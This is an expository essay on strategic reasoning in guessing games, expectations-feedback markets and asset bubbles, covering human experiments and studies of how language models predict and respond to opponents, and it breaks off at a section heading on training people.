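A two-player version helps separate these cases. The target, two-thirds of the midpoint between the two guesses, is always closer to the lower guess. For example, if one player guesses 0 and the other 50, the target is 16.7 and the 0 wins. A guess of 0 therefore wins or ties whatever the other player does, so expecting the other player to reason poorly is no reason to guess higher. The test isn't perfect, because someone certain that the other will guess 50 loses nothing by guessing 25. But anyone with the slightest doubt about that does better with 0.

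Barak and Costa-Gomes gave 72 students two versions of the two-player game, with targets of one-half and two-thirds of the average. Only six students guessed 0 in both, and another ten did so in one. Most could do the arithmetic, since 59 found a best response when the screen showed them their opponents' choices in a larger group. They had more trouble when they had to consider what an opponent might do. The students also predicted each other's choices in the two-thirds version, and only 17 had made a choice that plausibly fit their predictions. At least among these students, much of the distance between the guesses and 0 therefore seems to come from limited reasoning rather than a shrewd view of others.

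### What people expect of language models

The same students also played in groups of three, where 0 is no longer the best choice against every opponent. They played once against two other students and once against ChatGPT and Claude, for a prize of £3 each time. Their guesses averaged 29 against people and 23 against the language models. The share who guessed 0 rose from 4.2% against people to 15.3% against the models. Half of the students guessed lower against the models, by an average of 18 points, and 38% guessed higher, by an average of 7.

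Some of this drop may come from practice, because every student played against people first. In one of the four sessions, the three-player game against people was also the first task. Without that session, the difference in averages shrinks to 4.1 points and is no longer statistically significant, and the rise in zeros, from 5.6% to 16.7%, is only marginally significant (p = 0.066). The study is reasonable evidence that some people expect more of language models, but its evidence for the size of the effect is weak.

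Eleven students guessed 0 against the models and explained why. Six expected the models to reason their way to 0, or to know the answer from similar tasks. Four expected the models to cooperate so that everyone could share the prize, and one expected them to cooperate at least with each other. These last five were relying on the models to cooperate, so even a guess of 0 does not always show that a player trusts an opponent's reasoning.

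Both models guessed 50. Barak and Costa-Gomes had used ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, which were weak reasoners by later standards. The students who guessed 0 had misjudged their opponents badly but still won, because any guess below 50 beats two opponents who both guess 50.

### What language models expect of each other

Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, gave the game to 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each prompt described the opponents as humans, other AI models, or AI models "like you". Each model answered each prompt 50 times, for a total of 4,200 trials. The models never played one another, so the guesses show only what they expected of their opponents.

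Twenty-one of the models guessed significantly lower against AIs than against humans. Their median guesses were 20 against humans, 0 against other AIs and 0 against AIs like themselves. Twelve of the 21 had medians of 0 in both AI conditions, while the other nine lowered their guesses only partway to 0. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had medians of 20 against humans, 9 against other AIs and 7.5 against AIs like itself. Among the remaining seven models, GPT-3.5 Turbo typically guessed 50 whatever the prompt, and GPT-4.1 nano typically guessed 0.

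The models' expectations of people were fairly accurate. A guess of 20 is a best response to opponents who average 30. That is somewhat below the average of 37 that Nagel found, and almost exactly the average among Barak and Costa-Gomes's students.

Kim calls the ability to distinguish between these opponents "self-awareness", a behavioral definition that makes no claim about conscious experience. Kim concludes that the 21 models consider themselves more rational than other AIs, and other AIs more rational than humans. But a simpler explanation for the main result, guesses of 20 against humans and 0 against AIs, is a stereotype that computers calculate perfectly and people do not. Some of Barak and Costa-Gomes's human students seem to have held the same stereotype.

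The difference between "other AI models" and "AI models like you" is better evidence for Kim's label, because the only change is the reference to the model itself. The average guess fell in 20 of the 21 models (GPT-4.1's fell from 5.1 to 0.9), but the median fell in only eight. Symmetry could also explain the fall. A player who assumes the others are like it will expect them to guess the same number it does, and the only number that equals two-thirds of itself is 0. A player can reason this way without thinking highly of its own rationality.

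Kim's self-awareness classification measures whether a model treats opponents differently, which is not the same as whether it can predict its own play. GPT-4o's median guess against AIs like itself was 11, which is a best response to an average of 16.5, but its guesses in that condition averaged only 11.6. GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.3 in the same condition, which is nearly perfect for a contest among copies, yet Kim classifies it as lacking self-awareness because it also guessed 0 against humans.

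### Would 0 have won?

A guess is only good if it wins. Kim describes the guesses of 0 as "strategic mastery", and we can check this by imagining that the models had played each other, each making its average guess against AIs, as listed in Kim's appendix.

| Models in the contest | Average guess | Target |
|---|---|---|
| The 12 with medians of 0 in both AI conditions | 1.57 | 1.05 |
| The 21 that distinguished humans from AIs | 4.88 | 3.25 |
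| All 28 | 8.63 | 5.75 |

Against the full field, a guess of 0 misses the target by 5.75. If each model instead made its median guess, the target would be 5.18. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would win with a guess of 5, and the 13 models that guessed 0 would lose. Those 13 correctly worked out the equilibrium but overestimated the other models' reasoning, so they would have done better if they had doubted it more.

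The result depends heavily on who takes part, because a few naive players can pull up the average. Three older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku, account for 43% of the sum of all guesses. Without them, the target falls to 3.7. In a contest among the 12 models alone, 0 would be a good guess. But an agent in a mixed population may not know which of these contests it is in, and Kim's models could not tell from the phrase "other AI models" in their prompt.

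### Tests on newer models

The models in Kim's study date from 2025 or earlier. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in the guessing game against recorded human play, and also gave them multiple-choice questions from the International Economics Olympiad.

| Model | Guessing-game sessions won | Economics questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 17% | 78.4% |
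| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17% | 83.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 16% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10% | 94.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8% | 95.6% |

A 17% win rate is hard to judge without knowing the group size, since a player in a group of six would win about that often by chance. The differences between models are easier to interpret. GPT-5.4 did much better than GPT-4.1 on the economics questions but won less than half as many sessions. Newer models may reason more steps ahead than people do and expect people to do the same. The win rates alone can't confirm this, because a guess can lose by being too high as well as too low.

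Different models may reason to similar depths. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, ran 25 models through 38 games, including two guessing games. The models' scores for strategic depth ranged from 0.54 to 0.90 and did not vary systematically by developer. Cooperation rates varied far more, from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. An agent that meets an unfamiliar model may therefore have more reason to wonder whether the model will cooperate than how deeply it reasons. But the depth category covers five games, so models with similar scores could make quite different guesses in the guessing games.

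Another problem with the guessing game is that models have probably read about it. Decades of published research give its equilibrium and the typical human guesses, so a model may recall the answer 0 without reasoning. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) cites a study in which models kept playing the familiar strategy after changed payoffs had moved the equilibrium.

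Zhang and Sarkar therefore designed or adapted four games in which each level of reasoning leads to a different action. Many existing games lack this property. For example, when two players divide a pool of items, the best response to any demand is to claim whatever is left. A level-2 player then makes the same demand as a level-0 player, so nobody can tell them apart. In one of the new games, two players each request an amount from 50 to 70 and receive it. A player who requests exactly 2 less than the other gets a bonus of 24, and one who requests exactly 1 less gets a bonus of 8. A level-0 player requests 70, a level-1 player 68, and so on down to 50 at level 10.

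The study tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B. When the prompt described how deeply the opponent reasoned, every model came within one level of the correct action in more than 80% of trials in every game. Sonnet was exactly right only about half the time, because beyond level 4 it tended to stop one step short, though the steps it did take were correct. These models can therefore reason much further than the one or two steps typical of people, at least when they are told how deeply the opponent reasons.

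Agents in a market rarely get such a description, so Zhang and Sarkar also tested the models with only 30 of the opponent's past actions, which included some random variation. The models still chose the correct action in 80% to 91% of trials in the request game, but in fewer than 3% in a bargaining game. They conclude that accuracy drops sharply when models have to infer an opponent's level from its play.

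The bargaining result may be due more to the scoring. In this game, each player demands between 1 and 20. If the demands add up to 20 or less, each player gets what they asked for. Otherwise, the player with the lower demand gets 80% of it and the other gets nothing. A level-1 opponent should demand 19, and the study counts only 18 as the correct reply. But the opponent's choices vary randomly in the study, so it demands 19 only about 41% of the time and usually demands less. Against this opponent, demanding 18 earns 5.9 on average, while demanding 15 earns 10.5. A model that responded sensibly to the actions it saw would therefore earn more but still be marked wrong. The request game is a fairer test because its large bonus makes the opponent's play much more regular.

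### When beliefs and actions come apart

An agent can predict its opponents well but respond poorly to that prediction, or the reverse. Several 2026 studies ask models for their predictions as well as their choices. In one, from the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), Natarajkumar, Ito and Hadfi had four sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model play five rounds of a guessing game in which players choose numbers from 0 to 200 and aim for half the average. Before each round, every model predicted that round's average.

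Natarajkumar and colleagues report that the larger models tracked the average more accurately, but their figures only partly support this. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, was the least accurate, and its predictions missed by 31 on average. However, the 3-billion model was the most accurate, missing by 14, compared with 22 for the 7-billion model and 19 for the 14-billion model. In the last two rounds, the smallest model repeated the previous round's average.

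Size mattered more for how the models used their predictions. The smallest model often predicted an average and then guessed a number above it, although the target was half the average. This is poor reasoning whatever the model believed about the other players. The two larger models made choices that fit their stated intentions. When four copies of the same model played each other, the two larger models also lowered their guesses from round to round, as people do, while the two smaller ones hardly changed theirs.

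Teo tested the same family of models and concluded that each behaves like a player whose level depends on the model's size and does not change during a game. But Teo's evidence on repeated play comes from a different game, in which players decide how much to contribute to a shared pot. People's contributions fell over the rounds, while the models' stayed flat or rose. The larger Qwen models may therefore adjust to other players in one game but not in another.

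In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) studied three models with public weights: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models repeatedly played two-action games against opponents who chose each action with a fixed probability. The researchers trained linear probes, which are simple statistical tools, to estimate the opponent's probabilities from a model's internal activity. In about 95% of games, a best response to this estimate would have earned more than the model's own play. Llama achieved only 34% of the possible improvement over random choice. Acting on the probe's estimate would have closed 96% of the remaining gap.

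A probe's estimate may not count as the model's belief, because Sobotka and colleagues trained the probes to predict the truth. The probes therefore show what information a model contains, not necessarily what it relies on. In these games, a simple count of the opponent's past actions gives nearly the same estimate. But the result was similar when the models stated their own estimates in words, so the probes do not explain the whole gap. One cause of the gap was a preference for the letter A. The models usually made the better choice when it was labeled "A", but did so much less reliably when it was labeled "B".

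The models also had to answer with a single letter and no written reasoning. Zhang and Sarkar's models could reason first, and their actions closely matched their stated beliefs when they knew the opponent's level. The match was weaker when they had to infer the level from past play. They correctly identified opponents who did not reason at all, but then acted as if those opponents were several levels higher. Against opponents at the highest levels, where the correct action was often the lowest or highest one available, the models defaulted to the level-0 action in 64 of 80 trials.

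The gap between belief and action seems to be smaller in some newer models. Sobotka and colleagues found that it largely disappeared for GPT-5.4 mini in games with two actions but returned in games with three. In *Beyond Successful Play* (2026), GPT-5.4 almost exactly followed known rules for predicting an opponent, and it made better choices when the prompt supplied a correct belief about the opponent. Its own reports were a less reliable guide to its decisions. For models like this, forming an accurate belief about an opponent may be harder than acting on it.

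## When small doubts are amplified and when they are damped

In the guessing game, a player who expects the average to be 3 points higher should guess 2 points higher, so a few careless players raise the guesses of everyone who anticipates them. In a game of strategic substitutes, players who anticipate a mistake move the other way and cancel part of it. Haltiwanger and Waldman set out the underlying argument in *Rational Expectations and the Limits of Rationality* (1985) and applied it to whole economies in *Limited Rationality and Strategic Complements* (1989). They divide agents into naive ones, who follow some default, and sophisticated ones, who best-respond to the actual mix. With strategic complements, as in the guessing game, naive agents have disproportionate influence.

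### How far a few naive agents move the average

Suppose that everyone in a large group has the same equilibrium choice, and measure each choice by how far it lies above that number. If the average is m too high, an agent's best response is to choose bm too high. The slope b is positive for complements and negative for substitutes. A share s of the agents is naive and chooses d too high, whatever the others do. The rest know s and d and best-respond. The average error is then

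m = sd + (1 − s)bm, which gives m = sd × 1/(1 − b(1 − s)).

Here sd is the direct effect, the error that would remain if all the sophisticated agents stayed at the equilibrium. The fraction is the factor by which their response multiplies that error.

If 10% of the agents choose values that are 10 too high, their error alone raises the average by 1. With a slope of 2/3, as in the guessing game, the sophisticated agents choose 1.67 too high and the average ends up 2.5 too high, a multiplier of 2.5. With a slope of −2/3, they choose 0.42 too low and the average ends up only 0.625 too high, a multiplier of 0.625.

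The multiplier is the sum of the contributions from each step of reasoning. An agent that considers only the naive agents expects an average error of 1. Considering how the other sophisticated agents will respond adds 0.6, considering their response to that response adds 0.36, and the total approaches 2.5. With substitutes, the contributions alternate in sign (1 − 0.6 + 0.36 − ...), and the total approaches 0.625.

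This table gives the average error as a percentage of the naive agents' error. The slope of 20/21 comes from a laboratory market described below.

| Naive share | Slope 2/3 | Slope −2/3 | Slope 20/21 | Slope −20/21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 6% | 70% | 5% |
| 25% | 50% | 17% | 88% | 15% |
| 50% | 75% | 38% | 95% | 34% |

Sophisticated agents never make the error in the group's average larger than it would be if every agent were naive. But when actions are complements, they reduce it much less than one might expect. At a slope of 2/3, three-quarters of the group must be sophisticated to halve the error of an all-naive group, and at 20/21 more than 95% must be. At a slope of −2/3, 37.5% is enough.

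### When nobody is naive

The sophisticated agents respond to their forecast of the average, so merely believing that naive agents exist can shift their choices. Suppose that nobody is naive, but everyone thinks that 10% of the others are and that the rest know it. With a slope of 2/3, each agent expects the average to be 2.5 too high and chooses 1.67 too high. This raises the actual average by 1.67, more than the 1 that real naive agents would have added directly.

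The doubt can also be about what other agents believe. If all the agents are sure that nobody is naive, but think that the others hold the doubt just described, each expects an average error of 1.67 and chooses 1.11 too high. Each further level of belief multiplies the error by the slope again. With a slope of 2/3, the effect soon becomes negligible, but with a slope of 20/21, a doubt ten levels further up still has 61% of its original effect.

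With substitutes, a mistaken belief that 10% of the others are naive makes everyone choose 0.42 too low. This error is small and goes in the opposite direction from the one they expect naive agents to make. Experimenters can therefore use the direction of the error to tell agents who make the naive mistake from agents who only expect it of others.

### One stubborn forecaster

Hommes, Sonnemans and colleagues (2008), in *Expectations and bubbles in asset pricing experiments*, studied complements in a market where people forecast prices but do not trade. Six forecasters take part for 50 periods. The price in each period is

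price = (average forecast + 3)/1.05,

where 3 is the average dividend and 5% is the interest rate per period. The fundamental value is 3/0.05 = 60. A forecaster earns more for a smaller error and nothing for an error above 7.

The forecasters know the dividend and the interest rate, so they could work out the fundamental price of 60. They do not know the price equation or how many others are in the market (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026, *Machine Spirits*). They must also forecast two periods ahead, because they forecast the next price before seeing the current one.

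Suppose that one forecaster always predicts 160, which is 100 above the fundamental value. If the other five keep predicting 60, the price is about 76. They know exactly what the asset is worth, and they earn nothing, because their forecasts miss by 16. To earn money they have to predict the price that all six forecasts produce together. If x is the distance of that price above 60, then

x = (100 + 5x)/6 ÷ 1.05, so x ≈ 77.

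The price therefore stays at about 137, even though five of the six forecasters predict it perfectly. If the slope had the opposite sign, a higher average forecast would lower the price, and the same stubborn forecaster would pull it only about 9 below 60.

In the experiment, five of the six groups produced large bubbles, with prices reaching up to fifteen times the fundamental value. The price crashed once forecasts reached 1,000, a limit that participants learned of only when they tried to exceed it. Under the pricing equation, everyone's forecasts can be correct during a bubble if the price's gap above 60 grows by exactly 5% per period, but forecasters in four of the six groups extrapolated significantly faster growth. Hommes and colleagues attribute the bubbles to trend chasing, though prices and forecasts alone cannot show whether participants chased the trend because they thought it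 reasonable or because they expected the others to chase it.

### People in both kinds of market

*Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback* (Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues, 2009) compares two versions of a similar market. In the positive-feedback version, the price was (20/21) × (average forecast + 3), the same equation as before. In the negative-feedback version, it was (20/21) × (123 − average forecast), as for a crop that farmers plant more of when they expect a high price. Both versions added a little random noise and had an equilibrium price of 60. Participants forecast only one period ahead.

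The 78 participants formed thirteen groups of six. An earlier paper on the experiment, *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems* (2004), reports that prices in the six negative-feedback groups swung widely at first and then settled near 60, mostly well before the tenth period. In the seven positive-feedback groups, the forecasters agreed with each other almost at once, but the prices they agreed on drifted slowly around 60 or stayed above it. A single mistaken forecast barely disturbed the negative-feedback markets but set off larger swings in some positive-feedback groups.

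Much of this difference could arise without any beliefs about other people. Suppose all six forecasters predict the midpoint between the last price and their own last forecast. With negative feedback, forecasts that are 20 too high produce a price about 19 too low, so the next forecast is less than 1 away from 60. With positive feedback, the price is about 19 too high, so the next forecast is hardly closer to 60 than the last, and the error takes 29 periods to halve. The experiment confirms that complements make errors last, but it is weak evidence that doubt about others is the reason.

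Bubble size also depends on factors other than the slope. Prices in the positive-feedback groups stayed far below the peaks that Hommes and colleagues saw with the same slope. One difference is that participants in the earlier experiment had to forecast two periods ahead.

*Limited Rationality and Strategic Interaction* (Fehr and Tyran, 2007) comes closer to measuring beliefs. Groups of four students set prices between 1 and 30 for 30 periods, and each student also predicted the average price of the other three. Halfway through, everyone received new payoff tables that lowered the average equilibrium price from 25 to 12.5. In ten groups the best response rose as the others' prices rose, and in nine it fell at the same rate. Equilibrium payoffs and the payoff lost by missing the best response were the same in both conditions.

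| | Complements | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Average price in the first period after the change | 6.6 above equilibrium | 1.2 below equilibrium |
| Average prediction of others' prices in that period | 8.0 above equilibrium | 0.9 above equilibrium |
| Periods in which prices differed significantly from equilibrium | 8 | 0 |
| Participants with rational expectations after the change | 26% | 49% |

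Participants in both versions responded almost optimally to their own predictions, so the slow adjustment under complements came from their predictions about each other. The substitutes groups also showed the pattern that doubt about others should produce, with predictions slightly too high and prices slightly too low, but neither gap was statistically significant.

*Individual Irrationality and Aggregate Outcomes* (Fehr and Tyran, 2005) describes an experiment that tested doubt more directly. The game had strategic complements, and the average equilibrium price fell from 18 to 6. Some players saw their payoffs in money that had not been adjusted for the price level. This invites money illusion, the mistake of treating a larger sum as more valuable even when prices have risen just as much. In groups of four people, these players took a long time to lower their prices. When one person instead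 played against three computer programs they knew to be rational, prices fell quickly.

So most players seem to have understood the payoffs but doubted that the others did. But playing against the programs was also easier, because Fehr and Tyran told participants how the programs would respond to each price. That help, rather than the absence of doubt, may explain some of the improvement.

In a simulation in the same paper, four players who all expect last period's average price to continue take 12 periods to reach the new equilibrium, with either complements or substitutes. Replacing one of them with a fully rational player cuts this to 2 periods with substitutes but only to 11 with complements. With substitutes, the rational player sets a price well below the new equilibrium, which lowers the average that the others then expect to continue. With complements, it sets a price close to theirs.

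Real participants behaved differently from that rational player. In the substitutes groups, about 70% went straight to the new equilibrium without overshooting, as if they trusted the others to do the same. Fehr and Tyran suggest that substitutes make poor reasoning easier to notice and more expensive. For example, the stubborn forecaster's forecast of 160 misses the price by 23 with positive feedback but by 109 with negative feedback, an error that even a careless agent should notice.

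The layout of the payoff tables explains part of the contrast between complements and substitutes. *The Effects of Focal Points and the Strategic Environment* (2018) reports that changing which numbers stood out in the tables reduced the initial difference by 59%.

In *The strategic environment effect in beauty contest games*, Hanaki, Koriyama and colleagues (2019) avoided such tables by running guessing games with more than 1,000 people. The target was either 20 plus two-thirds of the others' average or 100 minus two-thirds of it. Both games have an equilibrium of 60, and their slopes are the 2/3 and −2/3 of the worked example. In groups of five or more, guesses were significantly further from 60 in the first game, where guesses are complements, than in the second. Groups of two to four showed no such difference. Theory predicts this for pairs, because the two games are equivalent when there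 are only two players.

In the cognitive hierarchy model, reasoning alone can produce this difference. Suppose players who take no steps guess 50 on average, and players take 1.5 steps on average, as in the earlier table. A one-step player guesses 53.3 with complements and 66.7 with substitutes. A two-step player expects 40% of the others to take no steps and 60% to take one. With complements, both types guess too low, and the two-step player's best response is 54.7. With substitutes, the first type guesses too low and the second too high, so their errors cancel and the best response is the equilibrium guess of 60. A level-2 player, who expects everyone else to take exactly one step, would miss 60 by 4.4 in either game. Damping therefore works better when agents expect others to reason to different depths.

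### Early language models in both markets

del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, gave Heemeijer and colleagues' two markets to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, models that OpenAI released in 2022 and 2023. Each market had six copies of one model. The prompt told them which kind of feedback applied, and they saw all past prices. The researchers varied how many of its own earlier explanations each copy could see.

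| | Negative feedback | Positive feedback |
|---|---|---|
| People | Settled within about 10 periods | Swung around 60, only sometimes settling |
| GPT-3.5 | Settled after about 25 periods | Made large, slow swings without settling |
| GPT-4 | Settled after 10 to 15 periods | Settled quickly, slightly above 60 |

These results are for copies that could see their last three explanations. When they could see only one, the GPT-4 copies did not settle in either market. Like people, both models followed trends under positive feedback but not under negative feedback.

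In the negative-feedback market, GPT-4 must have done something besides repeat the last price to correct its forecasts, perhaps averaging. The paper describes the models there as only repeating the last price, but that shrinks the error by less than 5% per period, so an error of 20 would take about 61 periods to fall to 1.

In a market with complements, a small change in one forecast can reverse the price trend, as one of GPT-3.5's price swings shows. In period 39, after a long rise, one copy of the model wrote that it expected the price to rise further, but its forecast was 2.5 lower than its previous one. The researchers attributed this to randomness in how the model generates answers. The price stopped rising, the other copies lowered their forecasts over the next few periods, and the decline lasted until the end of the experiment. This didn't require any copy to doubt another's reasoning,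 since each was reacting to the price.

GPT-4, the stronger model, was steadier in both markets. This may not count against the idea that capable agents amplify errors under complements, because GPT-4 interacted only with copies of itself and so had no weaker forecasters to accommodate. Saxena and colleagues found that in mixed populations of newer models, advanced models that would otherwise forecast the fundamental value start to follow trends when others do.

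### What to expect of capable agents, and when not to

The formula and the experiments suggest that capable agents will stabilize interactions with substitutes and may destabilize those with complements. The effect under complements depends on which agents they replace. In the formula, replacing a naive agent with a sophisticated one always reduces the average error, but under complements, replacing an agent that sticks to the equilibrium with one that predicts the others well increases it. In the forecasting market, five forecasters who always say 60, which is what the asset is worth, hold the price at 76, while with five perfect forecasters it stays at 137.

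The formula's prediction assumes that the naive agents all err in the same direction. Independent random mistakes would largely cancel out in a large group, leaving little to amplify. But copies of one model may well make the same mistake at the same time, so mistakes are less likely to cancel out in a group with many copies.

The sophisticated agents also need to know how many naive agents there are and how those agents err. If the sophisticated agents overestimate the number of naive agents or the size of their errors, they make the overall error larger when actions are complements and can overshoot the equilibrium when actions are substitutes.

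The slope also matters. *Are Long-Horizon Expectations (De-)Stabilizing?*, by Evans, Hommes and colleagues, predicts that asset prices fluctuate more when they respond more strongly to expectations. With complements, the multiplier grows without limit as b(1 − s) approaches 1. Above 1, each reasoning step adds more than the one before, and the formula no longer describes where the group will end up. Choices may move to the highest or lowest number allowed, or the game may have several equilibria.

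Steep slopes can also undo the damping when actions are substitutes. With a slope of −1.5 and 10% naive agents, the formula gives a multiplier of 0.43. But agents that reason one step at a time expect 1, then −0.35, then 1.47, then −0.99, moving further from 0.43 with every step. To reach the equilibrium, they would have to solve for it directly or adjust their forecasts only part of the way at each step.

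Experience can remove errors that reasoning does not. In Fehr and Tyran's complements groups, prices reached the new equilibrium after about twelve periods. But learning can lead to a bad result when there are several equilibria. Fehr and Tyran (2005) describe another pricing game with complements that had two stable equilibria, one of which gave every player more. Groups that saw payoffs adjusted for the price level soon reached the better equilibrium, while groups that saw unadjusted payoffs drifted to the worse one. Several players in the unadjusted groups set very low prices for a few periods to pull the others towards the better equilibrium, but this cost them money and they gave up.

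## Price bubbles: doubt about others or plain confusion?

A trader may knowingly pay $120 for an asset worth $100 if someone else seems likely to pay $140 for it tomorrow. This is resale speculation, also known as the greater-fool theory of bubbles. As *Why Bubbles Occur* points out, if there is a last day of trading, someone must end up holding the asset after paying too much for it. Traders can therefore push a price too high either because they don't understand what the asset is worth or because they do but doubt that everyone else does. Economists have argued since 1988 about which of these explains the bubbles that people produce in laboratory markets.

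### Why a known last period should rule out bubbles

A share pays a dividend at the end of each of 15 trading periods and then expires. Each dividend is 0, 8, 28 or 60, all equally likely, so the average is 24. In period 15, a risk-neutral buyer gets only the final dividend and will pay at most 24. In period 14, the buyer gets one dividend and can then resell for 24, so the share is worth 48. The same reasoning gives 72 in period 13 and 360 in period 1. These fundamental values equal the expected sum of the remaining dividends, so the chance to resell adds nothing to them.

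Each step back in time requires another level of belief. To rule out a high resale price, a buyer in period 14 has to believe that the traders in period 15 will be rational. A buyer in period 13 has to believe that the traders in period 14 will be rational and will believe the same of the traders in period 15. A buyer in period 1 needs 14 such levels.

Doubt at any level can bring the bubble back, even if every trader is rational. Suppose a trader in period 14 sees a 25% chance that someone will pay 80 for the share in period 15. Paying that much would be irrational whatever the buyer's attitude to risk, because the last dividend cannot exceed 60. The trader expects 24 from the dividend and 38 from resale (0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 24), so it will pay up to 62 for a share worth 48. A trader in period 13 that does not share this doubt, but thinks the traders in period 14 do, expects to resell at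 62 and will pay up to 86 for a share worth 72.

A bubble can also survive when every trader knows that the price exceeds the most the asset could possibly pay. Zheng (2008), in *Strong Bubbles and Common Expected Bubbles in a Finite Horizon Model*, studied such bubbles in markets where rational traders have private information and cannot sell shares they don't own. The bubble becomes impossible only when the overpricing is common knowledge. Common knowledge rules it out because today's buyer must think that a price at least as high is possible tomorrow, tomorrow's buyer must think the same about the day after, and the chain ends with a dividend that everyone knows to be lower than today's price. The proof also assumes that traders never forget what they once knew.

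### Not knowing when the others found out

In *Bubbles and Crashes*, Abreu and Brunnermeier (2003) describe a bubble that rational traders could end at any time but choose to ride. Enthusiasts who believe in a "new economy" keep the price growing faster than the fundamental value. The rational traders discover the overpricing one after another, and none knows whether it found out early or late. The price crashes once the rational traders have sold more than the enthusiasts can absorb.

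Suppose a bubble has a 1% chance of starting each month until it does. Once it starts, the price grows 3% a month faster than the fundamental value. News of the overpricing spreads at a steady rate, taking 30 months to reach all the rational traders, and the crash comes when 80% of them have sold. In Abreu and Brunnermeier's equilibrium, each trader waits about ten months after learning of the overpricing before selling.

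| Months since the bubble began | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The first rational traders learn of the overpricing |
| 10 | Those traders sell |
| 24 | 80% of the rational traders know, enough to end the bubble by selling together |
| 30 | All of them know |
| 34 | 80% have sold, and the price falls by 64% |

A trader that has just found out about the bubble knows it is at most 30 months old, so the crash is at least four months away. After that, the monthly chance of a crash starts at 3.9% and rises while the bubble lasts. The trader gains by waiting as long as this chance, multiplied by the 64% loss, is less than the 3% of extra growth. After about ten months the chance reaches 4.7%, which brings the expected loss to 3%, so the trader sells.

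The traders move their sales forward to get out before each other, but they stop short of eliminating the bubble. If everyone sells earlier, the bubble is smaller when it bursts and the crash does less damage, so waiting becomes more attractive. When the news spreads slowly enough, the rational traders never end the bubble, and it lasts until some outside limit stops it.

The overpricing never becomes common knowledge either. In the example, 80% of the traders know about it by month 24, but the crash comes before month 48, when 80% would know that 80% know.

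These traders do not doubt that the other informed traders are rational, but they do not know when the others learned of the overpricing. The model does need irrational enthusiasts, whose losses pay for the rational traders' profits, but the rational traders are certain that the enthusiasts exist. Better reasoning among the informed traders would therefore not end the bubble, though a public signal might. Abreu and Brunnermeier show that unexpected news can set off a crash even if it contains no information about the asset, because it gives traders a moment to sell together. If too few of them have learned of the overpricing by then, the attempt fails. Traders then conclude that the bubble is younger than they had feared, and even those who had sold buy back in.

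Abreu and Brunnermeier compare their traders to Stanley Druckenmiller, who ran a large hedge fund during the internet boom and knew that technology stocks were overpriced. He explained the fund's losses by saying, "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth."

### Knowing that a crash will come, but not when

Something similar can happen even when no one has private information about the asset. *Bubbles and Crashes with Partially Sophisticated Investors* (Bianchi and Jehiel, 2025) describes a market where everyone sees the same prices, and it is common knowledge that the market is overpriced and must crash. Some traders are fully rational and forecast correctly. The rest know only the average rates of buying and selling over the whole life of a bubble, and they expect those rates to apply in every period.

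Suppose a crash comes in the tenth period, 20% of traders are fully rational, and 10% of shareholders have to sell each period because they need cash.

| | Share of people with cash who buy | Share of shareholders who sell |
|---|---|---|
| Periods 1 to 8 | 100% | 10% |
| Period 9, when the rational traders leave | 80% | 28% |
| Period 10, the crash | 0% | 100% |
| Average, which the less sophisticated traders expect throughout | 88% | 21% |

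In the first eight periods, the less sophisticated traders see more buying and less selling than they expected. They take the surprisingly high prices as a sign that the price can rise further, so they stay in. The rational traders foresee this and sell in period 9. Their selling alarms the others, who all try to sell in period 10 and find no buyers. The equilibrium holds only if the price rises until period 9, which depends on how much new money the market attracts.

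The less sophisticated traders choose the best action given their beliefs, and they are right about how others behave on average, but they ignore how that behavior changes over the life of the bubble. They are not looking for a greater fool who reasons worse than they do. The rational traders have no doubts either, since they correctly predict what the others will do. So a bubble can form without uncertainty about anyone's rationality if some traders have a crude enough picture of how the others behave.

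Bianchi and Jehiel cite a survey by the economist Robert Shiller as evidence that investors often know they are in a bubble. Just before the stock market crash of October 1987, 84% of the institutional investors surveyed thought the market was overpriced. Of these, 78% thought other investors agreed, and 93% were still net buyers. These results fit both models, as well as ordinary resale speculation, so they aren't evidence for one explanation over the others.

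### Bubbles in the laboratory

In real markets nobody knows the fundamental value for certain, which makes it hard to prove that a bubble exists. Smith, Suchanek and Williams avoided this problem in 1988 by creating an asset whose value they could calculate. The 15-period share above has the dividends from one of their designs. Participants start with cash and shares and trade with each other. Their instructions include a table of the share's value in every period. Prices in these markets still often rose far above fundamental value and then crashed.

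Smith and colleagues attributed the bubbles to "a lack of common, not irrational, expectations." In their view, participants understood the dividend table but were unsure how the others would use that information. If this explanation is right, traders overpay because they hope to resell at a profit, and they should stop overpaying when resale is impossible.

Lei, Noussair and Plott (2001), in *Nonspeculative Bubbles in Experimental Asset Markets*, forbade buyers to resell and sellers to buy back, but bubbles and crashes still occurred. Some buyers paid more than the largest total dividend they could receive, which guaranteed a loss. Lei and colleagues suggest that much of the trading happened because participants had nothing else to do. When participants could also trade in a second market, 6 of 36 still bought at a guaranteed loss at least once.

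This result shows that some participants are irrational, or at least badly confused. Doubt about others may still matter when resale is possible. If anything, the result makes that doubt more reasonable, because a trader who expects to meet a confused buyer is probably right.

Later experiments supported the confusion explanation. Most people are not used to a share that steadily loses value. In two 2012 studies, Huber, Kirchler and Stöckl found that prices stayed much closer to fundamental value when participants saw the values in a graph rather than a table, or when the instructions called the asset stock in "a depletable gold mine". But everyone in a market received the same information and could assume that the others had too, so the clearer presentation could have reduced each person's confusion, their doubts about the others, or both.

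### Training people in secret

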